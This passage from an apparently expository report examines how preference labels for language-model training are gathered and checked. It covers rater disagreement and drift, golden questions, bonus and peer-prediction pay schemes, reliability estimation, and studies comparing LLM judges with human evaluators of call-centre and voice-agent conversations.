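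*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that such mixtures may partly explain why agreement is so often low. Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports this, since people given a short definition disagreed about as much as people going by their personal opinions. But InstructGPT's raters had much more guidance than that, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from the mixture.

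One practical remedy is to record which rule each rater used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually leave no such record and proposes that they should. Services Australia similarly requires its evaluators to mark which criterion an agent missed. If two preference raters cite different rules, the guidelines probably need an order of priority. If they cite the same rule and still disagree, they may need examples or practice. If neither can find a rule that applies, the developer has to write one or accept that the choice is a matter of taste.

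### Minority views and definite standards

Calibration requires raters to settle their differences, which destroys the information that descriptive labelling is supposed to collect. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. If raters from these groups are a minority in a calibration session, the others may teach them to pass comments that they would find abusive as users, and their objections will then be missing from the labels.

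Majority voting loses the same information, even if raters never meet. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore calls on developers to choose raters who reflect the people the model will serve and to publish each rater's labels. Those labels only help if somebody uses them, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

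*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that raters may sometimes have authority over the result because they represent the public. In that case, a developer should not remove raters for disagreeing, and its own golden questions make no sense. A randomly chosen group could settle a disputed question much as a jury does. But a few hired contractors don't represent the public just because they give their own opinions. Getting representative views takes far more people than the three to five who usually label a comparison. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

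The argument for settling these disagreements is that a model often needs one definite standard. A social media company has to remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Similarly, a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks how to discipline a pet physically, even if raters are divided over whether it should explain. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so outsiders can dispute it, which they can't do when the standard exists only as an average of anonymous raters' preferences.

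On factual questions, a rater who prefers an answer that gives the wrong benefit rate is mistaken, and that preference does not deserve protection as a minority view. Questions of value may still need a definite standard, but the developer has to choose it, and raters who only learn to apply it have no say in that choice. The best time to hear minority views is therefore before the developer sets the standard. Calibrating raters to it afterwards does little further harm, provided the developer does not present the labels as evidence of what people prefer.

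Much preference labelling concerns things like length and layout rather than facts or values. A single standard for these is convenient but seldom necessary, because a chatbot can give short answers to one user and long answers to another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends dividing the task into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. For example, a developer could calibrate raters on accuracy but let them judge length by their own preference.

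Keeping raters who disagree may also do less harm than developers fear. In the summarisation project, leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Less confident labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the model.

### Changes over time

The summarisation researchers also worried about "labeler drift". In most batches, they included some comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people, and they tracked how often raters preferred the model's. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and can detect a shared change in taste, but it can miss opposite changes that cancel out, or a change that affects only other kinds of summary.

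Performance can also fall within a single session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine people in an image-labelling project who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their work. These nine were singled out because their accuracy fell, so they show that attention checks can miss such a decline but not how common it is. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

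Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a longer decline in agreement. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a short training phase, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh and last. The researchers used a version of kappa that assumes raters guessing at random would pick each of the five labels equally often. Because two labels covered most of the tweets, the usual version would give about 0.68 for the whole project instead of 0.76.

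Agreement depended strongly on how much time passed between the first and last student's labels for a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Better judgement could explain part of this. The students labelled the early batches closer together, when their training was recent and they were presumably less tired. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the last one had an average gap of more than 20 days. But the labels made within a minute of each other agreed even better than the first batch as a whole. The study also had no independent correct labels, so it can't show whether the students judged those tweets more accurately.

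Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students lost concentration, because two of them increasingly repeated the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, since tweets in random order with the dataset's mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6. The students also worked faster over time, but the researchers found no link between speed and agreement.

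The paper's main explanation for the near-perfect agreement is that people who label a tweet at the same time may have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. If that were the only cause, agreement should fall gradually as the time between labels grows. Instead, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passed a minute, then stayed there for gaps of up to a day, although the group with gaps of 1 to 60 minutes is small. People's energy and standards probably don't change that much in a few minutes.

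The timing suggests that the students worked together. They typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so a minute covers only about three to seven tweets. Three people working separately would rarely stay that close together over hundreds of tweets. The software hid their labels from one another, but it could not stop them from talking. Conferring or copying would also explain why they agreed so well even though the line between negative and neutral tweets was often unclear. The summarisation researchers also agreed more often on comparisons they had discussed, about 95% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% on most comparisons.

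Conferring therefore seems the most likely explanation for most of the 0.98, but nobody has tested it. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period. If the students conferred, a set period could raise kappa by giving annotators more chances to confer. The researchers have published the time of every label, so there is a simple way to check. If one student usually labelled first and the other two gave the same answer a few seconds later, those two were probably copying. If the order varied, the students may have discussed the tweets or just worked side by side. A new project could separate those two possibilities by having people work at the same time but see the tweets in different orders.

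## Experiments with hidden checks and pay in preference labelling

Raters who copy one another agree very well, so a developer needs a test of their care that doesn't depend on agreement. The usual test is the golden question, a task with a known answer hidden among ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that a good golden question must have a certain answer and that raters must not be able to tell it from an ordinary task.

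### Certain answers that look ordinary

Certainty matters because the careless raters in the paper's main example read some of their tasks carefully and click at random on the rest. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a rater who reads every task from one who reads 80% of them. On a question that every careful reader answers the same way, the first rater is always right and the second is right 90% of the time. After 29 such questions, the second has about a 95% chance of having made at least one mistake. On a question that divides careful readers 60 to 40, the first rater picks the majority's answer 60% of the time and the second 58%. The developer would need about 6,500 of those questions to tell the two raters apart equally well.

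If raters can see which tasks are checks, they can read those carefully and click through the rest, much as some fundraisers invented more pledges once nobody reported the bad ones. A small set of golden questions has the same weakness, because raters who talk to each other will notice which tasks recur. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

The two conditions conflict to some extent. In a dataset where most pairs of answers are close in quality, a comparison with one obviously better answer stands out. A rater may also get it right at a glance, without the careful reading that closer comparisons need. Golden questions therefore test attention better than they test judgement.

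To find candidates for hidden checks cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to pick the comparisons it predicted most confidently. On most of six preference datasets, the most confident tenth of its predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. But a reward model is trained on earlier raters' choices, so its confidence may only mean that those raters shared a taste, such as for long answers. The researchers suggest that human experts check the selection, which seems essential if pay depends on it.

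### How many checks are enough

Take a careful rater who gets 90% of golden questions right and a careless one who gets 60% right:

| Rule for passing | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 checks right | 81% | 36% |
| At least 16 of 20 checks right | 96% | 5% |

Two checks pass more than a third of careless raters and fail almost a fifth of careful ones. If most raters are careful, they can also make up most of those who fail. Among 1,000 raters of whom 100 are careless, two checks would fail 64 careless raters and 171 careful ones, so nearly three-quarters of those who lost their bonus would be careful raters. Twenty checks would fail 95 careless raters and 39 careful ones.

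Mistakes in the answer key also make careful raters more likely to fail. If the key is wrong on 5% of golden questions, a careful rater matches it 86% of the time, and the chance of reaching a pass mark of 16 out of 20 falls from 96% to 86%.

Checking adds proportionally less work when each rater labels more. Twenty golden questions add 2% to the work of someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, but would triple the work of someone who labels ten.

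### A bonus for passing

Liu, Cai and colleagues model the employer and the rater as players who move in turn. The employer first sets a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark. The rater then chooses how much care to take, which the employer can't see. Their payoffs are

rater: G(pay) − E(care)

employer: M(care) − pay

G is the value of the money to the rater, E is the burden of the effort on the rater, and M is the value of the labels to the employer. Each further improvement in care adds more to E than the last and less to M. The employer estimates the rater's care from the answers to the golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

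Raters in this model dislike uncertain pay, so the employer has to compensate them for the risk of missing the bonus through bad luck. With n golden questions, this risk falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little under 60%. The risk would fall much faster if raters stayed equally careful, but a rater who is almost sure of the bonus can save effort. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, for example, someone who is 90% accurate will almost certainly pass, and still has about a 98% chance after slipping to 87%. The employer can raise the pass mark to prevent this, but then the rater works close to the mark and can again miss it through bad luck.

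A fixed payment for each correct check avoids some of this problem. Compare a $10 bonus for getting at least 16 of 20 checks right with 50 cents for each right answer:

| Rater's improvement in accuracy | Extra expected pay, $10 bonus | Extra expected pay, 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 85% | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| From 90% to 95% | $0.41 | $0.50 |
| From 95% to 100% | $0.03 | $0.50 |

The bonus rewards improvement strongly near the pass mark and hardly at all well above it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared the bonus with payment per check mathematically. With payment per check, the employer's loss from being unable to see the rater's care shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut it by three-quarters. They prove that no other scheme shrinks it at a faster rate.

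Both results assume a rater who weighs only money against effort. The "rational cheater" model in the fundraising study also included a term for conscience, and the typical fundraiser hardly cheated at all. Conscientious raters would not reduce their effort as these formulas predict, so a developer who uses the formulas to set their pay might spend a lot on checks for little benefit.

### An experiment with 90 annotators

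Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw nine requests, most for something harmful or illegal, with two answers to each, and had to choose the safer answer. Seven were ordinary tasks and two were checks. The researchers chose ordinary tasks with fairly clear answers so that they could score those too. They explained in the instructions that everyone would receive base pay and could earn a bonus worth half that amount by getting both checks right.

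For 45 people, the checks were real golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence that announced an attention check and told them which answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven ordinary tasks:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
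| Announced attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better at identifying good annotators, but their evidence is weak. They report no confidence intervals or significance test, and each person did only seven tasks, so scores vary a good deal by luck. Even if each group of 45 had split evenly into people who passed and people who failed, which is about the most favourable case, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of at least 7 points in each group. The gap between the two groups' differences is 4.1 points, with a margin of error of at least 10. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people who fail a golden question also do worse on ordinary tasks, but very little that hidden checks work better than announced ones.

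Some careful people may also have failed the announced checks. One check included an added sentence telling annotators to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although the main instruction was to choose the safer answer. Someone who followed the main instruction and overlooked the added sentence would have lost the bonus. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) cites earlier research finding that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

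Even raters who failed a real golden question got 81% of the ordinary tasks right, far more than random clicking would produce. A developer who threw out all of these raters' labels would lose about four correct labels for each wrong one.

The experiment can't show whether checks or bonuses made anyone work harder, because everyone had both. Testing that would have required a third group with the same total pay and no checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study of recruitment tasks in which rewards based on golden questions improved workers' accuracy, but those workers were not comparing model answers.

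### Asking the rater again

Many comparisons have no certain answer, so the developer needs another way to judge raters, such as having an expert label some of the same comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels the expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from a less attentive one. On three preference datasets with many close calls, even an ideal expert who knew exactly how the population would divide on each comparison needed between 100 and 500 labels per rater. On a fourth, where most preferences were clear, the expert needed far fewer. A developer who could afford to have experts label several hundred comparisons per rater every week could simply use the experts as the raters, but their work would also need checking.

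They propose repeating some comparisons without warning and counting how often the rater gives the same answer. In their model, the chance of a match is

1/2 + a × (1 − d) / 2

where a is the share of comparisons the rater treats carefully and d is the inconsistency that remains when the rater is careful. The method compares raters only with themselves, so it does not penalise someone for having unusual tastes. In the paper's calculations, it needed fewer checks than the ideal expert over a wide range of conditions, especially where most comparisons were close.

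This advantage depends on d being small, and the calculations assumed values for d instead of measuring it. A match rate of 90% could come from a careless rater (a = 0.8, d = 0) or from an attentive one who is sometimes torn (a = 1, d = 0.2). In the study where people repeated comparisons after three days, they made the same choice only 68% of the time, which implies a d of 0.64 if they were fully attentive. That match rate is 18 points above random clicking, whereas InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, almost 23 points above. On these figures, checking a rater against a colleague would reveal more about the rater's care than repeating a question. However, the figures come from different tasks, and only ten people repeated their choices.

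Repeated items also miss consistent bad habits. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every time, as will one who asks a chatbot that gives the same reply twice.

### Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

When several raters label the same comparisons, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, such as how often the rater says "tie" when the first answer is actually better. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choice, and uses it to fill in the tables. It then uses the tables to revise the guess, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

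Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses the first answer, and two who are right 60% of the time choose the second. If both answers were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds in favour of the first are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the first answer has an 80% chance of being right, although it lost the vote by two to one.

This method works well when each item has a correct answer. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators sorted products, and the method identified the correct category six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage was about half as large when the simulation had no adversarial annotators.

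Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to preference data. The 227 annotators in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.646, whereas choosing at random among the three labels would give about 0.33. Most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Those below 0.4 had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so their scores were weak evidence of how good they were, and a developer who dismissed them would mainly be dismissing newcomers.

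The method also turned many narrow majorities into ties, raising the share of tied MultiPref comparisons from 12% under simple aggregation to 29%. Huang and colleagues left ties out of the training data and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. One language model they trained this way won 46.6% of its contests on a benchmark of hard requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. Another model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most results improved across different training methods, a few of them by a lot.

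Part of the gain may come from dropping unclear comparisons rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. Just removing the comparisons that annotators had felt least confident about raised the first model's rate to 45.2%, half of the improvement. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as if it were a person. Training improved in most cases there too, although the third label on one comparison may not have come from the same person as the third label on the next.

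A related approach adds each worker's reliability to the standard formula behind reward models. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap between two items' scores by a number for each worker, which is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for a saboteur. With a gap of 2, these workers would pick the better item 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. The method was tested on judgements of which face was older and which text was harder to read, which could be checked against independent records. It ordered 79.21% of face pairs and 69.6% of text pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% and 68.0% for the standard formula.

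The gain on faces may be small because the people who built that dataset had already used golden questions to remove bad workers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of all workers, the standard formula got much worse, while theirs held up well. Estimating reliability seems most useful to a developer who has bought labels from a poorly checked crowd, and seems to add little after good screening.

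### Paying for informative agreement

A bonus for matching a colleague gives raters a reason to agree without reading the answers. For instance, if the first answer is usually better, everyone can earn the bonus by always choosing it. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to reward only informative agreement, by paying for agreement where two honest raters should agree and deducting for agreement where they should not.

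In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed such a rule for comparisons. Suppose Ana compares tuna with squid, Ben compares salmon with squid, and Cleo compares salmon with tuna. Ana gains $1 if she and Ben both choose the first item listed or both choose the second, and loses $1 if she and Cleo do. If Ana prefers tuna, squid is probably the weaker item, so Ben is more likely to choose salmon over squid than Cleo is to choose salmon over tuna. If their chances of choosing salmon are 62% and 38%, Ana expects to earn 24 cents by answering "tuna" and to lose 24 cents by answering "squid". If all three always choose the first item, Ana's gain and loss cancel out.

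Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest answers pay best as long as everyone else is honest. No other strategy that all raters share pays more, though raters would earn the same if everyone reversed their answers. The researchers also checked the payment rule on existing records of people's tastes in sushi and music, where honesty again had the stronger incentive. They did not pay anyone under the rule, so it remains unclear whether ordinary raters would understand it. A developer would need at least three answers to each prompt to use it for preference labelling.

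*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to catch raters who copy a chatbot. Ordinary agreement scores tend to favour such raters. The developer has a language model label the comparisons, then groups them by that label. Within each group, the method rewards two raters for agreeing on the same comparison and penalises them for giving matching answers to different ones. Two raters who only repeat the model's label give the same answer throughout a group, so their rewards and penalties cancel out.

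To test this on MultiPref, the researchers replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the commonest label. They measured the chance that an honest annotator would score higher than a cheater:

| Method | Average | Level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Peer prediction, ignoring the chatbot | 0.70 | 0.43 |
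| Peer prediction, allowing for the chatbot | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so with some mixtures of cheaters the first three methods did worse than guessing. They did well when few raters copied GPT-4, and Dawid–Skene was often the best when nobody did.

Even 0.85 is too low to justify automatic dismissal, since an honest annotator would score below a cheater about 15% of the time. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted all the original annotators as honest and some of them may have cheated. But the test favoured the method, because the developer's labels and the cheaters' came from the same chatbot. In practice the developer would have to guess which chatbot raters use. An honest rater whose views matched the chatbot's would earn almost nothing.

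### Honest dissent

The main objection to all these methods except repeated questions is that they can penalise raters for honest disagreement. Suppose three of the 20 golden questions are matters of taste, and a careful rater prefers the "wrong" answer to each. That rater's chance of getting at least 16 right falls from 96% to about 56%. A rater who wants the bonus will learn to give the answer they think the checker expects.

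Estimating raters' reliability can disadvantage dissenters even more. If every comparison set a brief answer against a detailed one, and 70% of raters always preferred the brief answer while 30% always preferred the detailed one, the Dawid–Skene method would probably treat the brief answer as the truth. It would then estimate that the minority are always wrong and count each of their votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the brief one. In the formula that Shejole and colleagues use, such a rater gets a negative number, as a saboteur would. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but their method still gives less influence to people who differ from it.

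Peer prediction protects dissenters only if they don't know they are in the minority. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that a rater's own preference is the best available clue to what others will say. A rater who likes detailed answers but knows that most colleagues do not can earn more by pretending to share their taste.

The simplest remedy is to use golden questions only where facts or the written guidelines settle the answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends deciding how far a task depends on personal beliefs before treating disagreement as noise. A developer who asks about accuracy and style separately can check only the accuracy answers, with a pass mark that allows a few misses. Raters should also be able to skip comparisons. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a payment scheme by Shah and Zhou that uses golden questions to encourage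 raters to skip when unsure.

For matters of taste, repeated questions are fairer, provided the developer does not treat every change of mind as carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring raters on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes. If a rater passed these tests but disagreed with the others, the developer would treat the disagreement as a real preference and keep the labels. However, the developer would also keep labels from a rater who is consistently wrong about a fact.

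Standard models can mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for bad ones. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead lets different groups of annotators have different true answers. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the real values, with no significant difference between majority and minority groups. But the method needs enough minority annotators on each item to tell dissent from spam, and Huang and colleagues point out that very few public datasets have more than one label per comparison.

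Nobody yet knows how often real raters hide their views to earn a bonus, because these studies used simulated cheaters, existing labels or tasks with clear answers. A developer could test this by first paying raters a flat rate to compare answers that differ only in length or tone. All the raters would then judge a new set of similar comparisons, with a randomly chosen half earning a bonus for matching their colleagues and the rest staying on flat pay. If minority choices became rarer only in the bonus group, the bonus would be increasing agreement by discouraging honest answers.

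## Comparisons of automated evaluators with human ones

When a language model scores calls or compares answers, no bonus depends on the scores, so there is no incentive to misreport them. The model can still be wrong, and it may make the same mistake every time. According to McNair and Webber, most large call centres now use AI scoring routinely, yet customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved often look much the same as before. AI developers also use models to judge other models' answers, so both industries need to know how far they can trust these scores.

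### One evaluator for every call

In its 2021 white paper, COPC argued that call centres with automated scoring no longer need calibration between people, because the software is the only evaluator and scores every call consistently. This is partly right, since an agent's result can't depend on who listened if one evaluator scores everything. Scoring every call also removes the chance variation from small samples and makes the call centre much more likely to find rare compliance errors.

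COPC overstated the case when it said that automated evaluation gives an unbiased view of performance. Suppose one of ten human evaluators wrongly marks agents down for saying goodbye informally. Such an agent loses the point on about a tenth of scored calls, and the other nine evaluators may notice the mistake in a calibration session. An automated evaluator with the same fault deducts the point on every call, with no other evaluators to notice the mistake.

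COPC added that the software is only as good as its training and the people who manage it, and that a call centre must keep it calibrated with customers' and the business's needs. McNair and Webber find that such tools measure rule-following more reliably than results for the customer. In their example, an agent correctly refuses a customer's refund request under company policy. The software passes the call and may even count the problem as solved, although the customer leaves without a refund.

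### Changing details that should not matter

One way to find a repeated error is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models this way, using 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a call-centre software company. The models judged versions of a call that differed in one of 13 ways, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer.

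Some changes altered the agent's apparent identity, such as their gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others added background information, such as the agent's job title or past scores, the type of customer, or the weather. The rest made the agent's language more or less direct, polite, formal or emotional. Another model checked that the altered transcripts kept their meaning, and people then audited the results.

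| What differed between versions | Verdicts that changed, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Name suggesting a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| The same, plus matching words or phrases | 9.7% |
| Name suggesting a different religion | 6.3% |
| The same, plus religious expressions | 9.2% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Type of customer | 9.6% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

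When two versions differ only in irrelevant ways, they have the same right answer, so a changed verdict means one of the verdicts is wrong. The models must therefore have been wrong at least 8.2% of the time on average when the coaching notes differed.

The smaller figures are harder to interpret. When the models scored an unchanged transcript again, 3.8% of verdicts changed on average, so inconsistency could explain more than half of the 6.0% that changed when names were changed. The measure also counts changes in either direction. If a different name turns as many passes into fails as fails into passes, individual agents get arbitrary verdicts but the group's average stays the same. Some changes in style may also have justified a different verdict, since a warmer apology is relevant to a question about empathy.

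A call centre that tested only whether the software repeated its own scores would have missed the problem in some models. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on an unchanged transcript, but it changed 10.6% of its verdicts when the details varied.

When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models, the share of changed verdicts fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 4.2 points, while the share rose slightly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Choosing a different model could help more, since the overall share ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for a small Llama model. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to that choice. GPT-4o mini answered 79% of questions correctly and changed 10.9% of its verdicts, while a version of GPT-5 mini answered 81% correctly and changed 6.3%.

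A simpler remedy for coaching notes is to leave them out of the prompt. The model doesn't need an agent's history to judge one call, just as a human checker doesn't need to see the first evaluator's score. A call centre can also remove names, but it can't remove an agent's way of speaking without changing the call.

Accuracy figures can also mislead when most calls are good. The test used equal numbers of yes and no answers, and the most accurate model, Amazon's Nova Premier, matched the human labels 94% of the time. Suppose a model is right about 94% of good calls and 94% of bad ones, and 5% of calls break a rule. In 1,000 calls, it would catch 47 of the 50 bad ones but also fail 57 good ones, so more than half of the calls it failed would be good. At that error rate, someone should probably review a failed call before it affects an agent's pay. COPC also expects quality staff to recognise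 when an automated score misses context.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 against human annotators

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained annotators on 242 conversations between customers and automated voice assistants. The scores were therefore for software, not call-centre workers. People typically needed 24 to 36 minutes to score each conversation, which explains the interest in automation.

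These are the average scores for the telecom conversations, with the first annotator representing the human view:

| Quality | Annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used few unnecessary turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Asked before taking irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Reached the goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
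| Number of turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The models' scores were fairly close to the annotator's on efficiency and on whether the assistant made needed confirmations, in both retail and telecom. The models were much more lenient than the annotator about whether the assistant reached the customer's goal after mishearing something. The largest gap was on irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan, though it was smaller in retail, where the annotator's score was 0.69 and the models' were 0.51 and 0.43.

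Singh and colleagues' definitions imply that the models were stricter about safety than the human annotator, although the researchers conclude the opposite. A high score means that the assistant got the customer's consent before acting, so the annotator rated it as almost always safe and the models rated it as rarely safe. This reading fits the researchers' explanation that the models sometimes treated handing a customer with a locked SIM card to a person as a failure to finish the job, even though it can be the safe choice.

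The scoring rules may be partly to blame. A separate "safety recall" score also measures how often the assistant asked for confirmation when it should have, which is almost the same thing as the second row of the table. GPT-4.1 gave 0.19 for safety recall but 0.93 for the score in that row, while the annotator gave 0.86 and 1.00. When one evaluator scores nearly the same thing so differently, the call centre should clarify the scoring rules before blaming the model.

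In the study's three setups, the assistant knew nothing extra about the customer, had a fixed description of them, or inferred details during the conversation. Most gaps between the annotator's and GPT-5's scores kept the same direction across the setups, although some changed considerably in size. In retail, the annotator's score for avoiding needless confirmations was 0.95 times GPT-5's in the first setup and 1.93 times in the third. The evaluator's scoring prompt stayed the same throughout, so comparing the setups can't show how much the prompt matters.

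All these comparisons use averages, which can hide disagreement about individual conversations, just as matching totals can hide disagreement about scorecard items. In retail, the annotator's averages for ten qualities correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.91 and GPT-5's at 0.94, but much of this comes from the number of turns needed for recovery, which is far larger than the other scores. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. In telecom, they were only 0.30 and 0.59 even with it included. The third annotator's retail averages were also identical in all three setups for every quality, which is very unlikely if the annotator scored each setup separately.

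### Agreement with the average person

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring prompt more directly. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking for missing information or leaving an important decision to the user. When they reworded the introduction to the scoring rules or reordered the rules or examples, o3's scores still agreed at about 0.9 (Krippendorff's alpha).

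A group of 468 crowdworkers also assessed 900 answers, with about five people per answer. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while individual crowdworkers' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. This suggests that o3 could replace a single crowdworker for predicting how a group of them would score an answer.

Closer agreement with the average human rating doesn't show that an automated evaluator is more accurate than a human one. Averaging cancels much of the random error in individual judgements, so a steady evaluator can match the average better than an erratic one. Mistakes that most people share, such as favouring longer answers, remain in the average, so a model with the same bias will match it better than a careful person does.

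Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat crowdworkers as a source of truth. When the researchers inspected disagreements between the crowdworkers and the model, they tended to side with the model, perhaps because the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time. This is some evidence in the model's favour, but the researchers had also written the scoring rules. Four models agreed with one another at between 0.72 and 0.80, which is encouraging only if they don't make the same errors.

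A newer study, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to models. It re-examined three software tests in which people and models had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. It compared each person with the median of the others, and the model with the median of everyone. The best model from each original study scored below the human level overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

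He and colleagues also explain why models can appear to beat people on disputed items. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so their agreement on it is bound to be low. A model doesn't have this handicap because its ratings weren't used to select the items. When the researchers replaced the model with a held-out rater on disputed code summaries, that person also appeared to beat the other people. *HumanAgencyBench* avoids this problem because its main comparison covers all the answers.

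Low agreement can be just as misleading. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models and three trained people used 72 codes to label 2,560 messages from educators. Agreement averaged 0.30 between models and people, compared with 0.52 between people. But an expert who didn't know which coding was which preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the people shared. Blind comparison is a better test of quality than agreement, although this study relied on one expert's judgement.

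### Calibrating an automated evaluator

To calibrate an automated evaluator, a call centre needs a reference set of carefully scored calls. Several people should score each call without seeing the model's score, then settle their disagreements. Routine human scores may be too inaccurate for this. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates, from the firm's early work in the field, that manual scoring is 70% to 80% accurate and that a largely automated process could exceed 90%. These figures are rough, but if human labels were right only 75% of the time, even a perfect evaluator would match them on only 75% of yes-or-no questions.

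A model's agreement with human raters can also be compared with the raters' agreement with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skills such as resolving conflict. After several rounds of calibration, their kappa was still only 0.45 to 0.64, and a model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The model could therefore plausibly replace one expert, but the skills may need clearer definitions before scores from either experts or the model affect a person's career.

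The reference set also needs roughly 100 bad calls for a call centre to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of them the model catches. If 2% of calls break a rule, finding 100 takes a random sample of about 5,000. Staff can find bad calls faster through complaints and repeat calls, but relying on calls the model has marked as failing would leave out the bad calls it missed.

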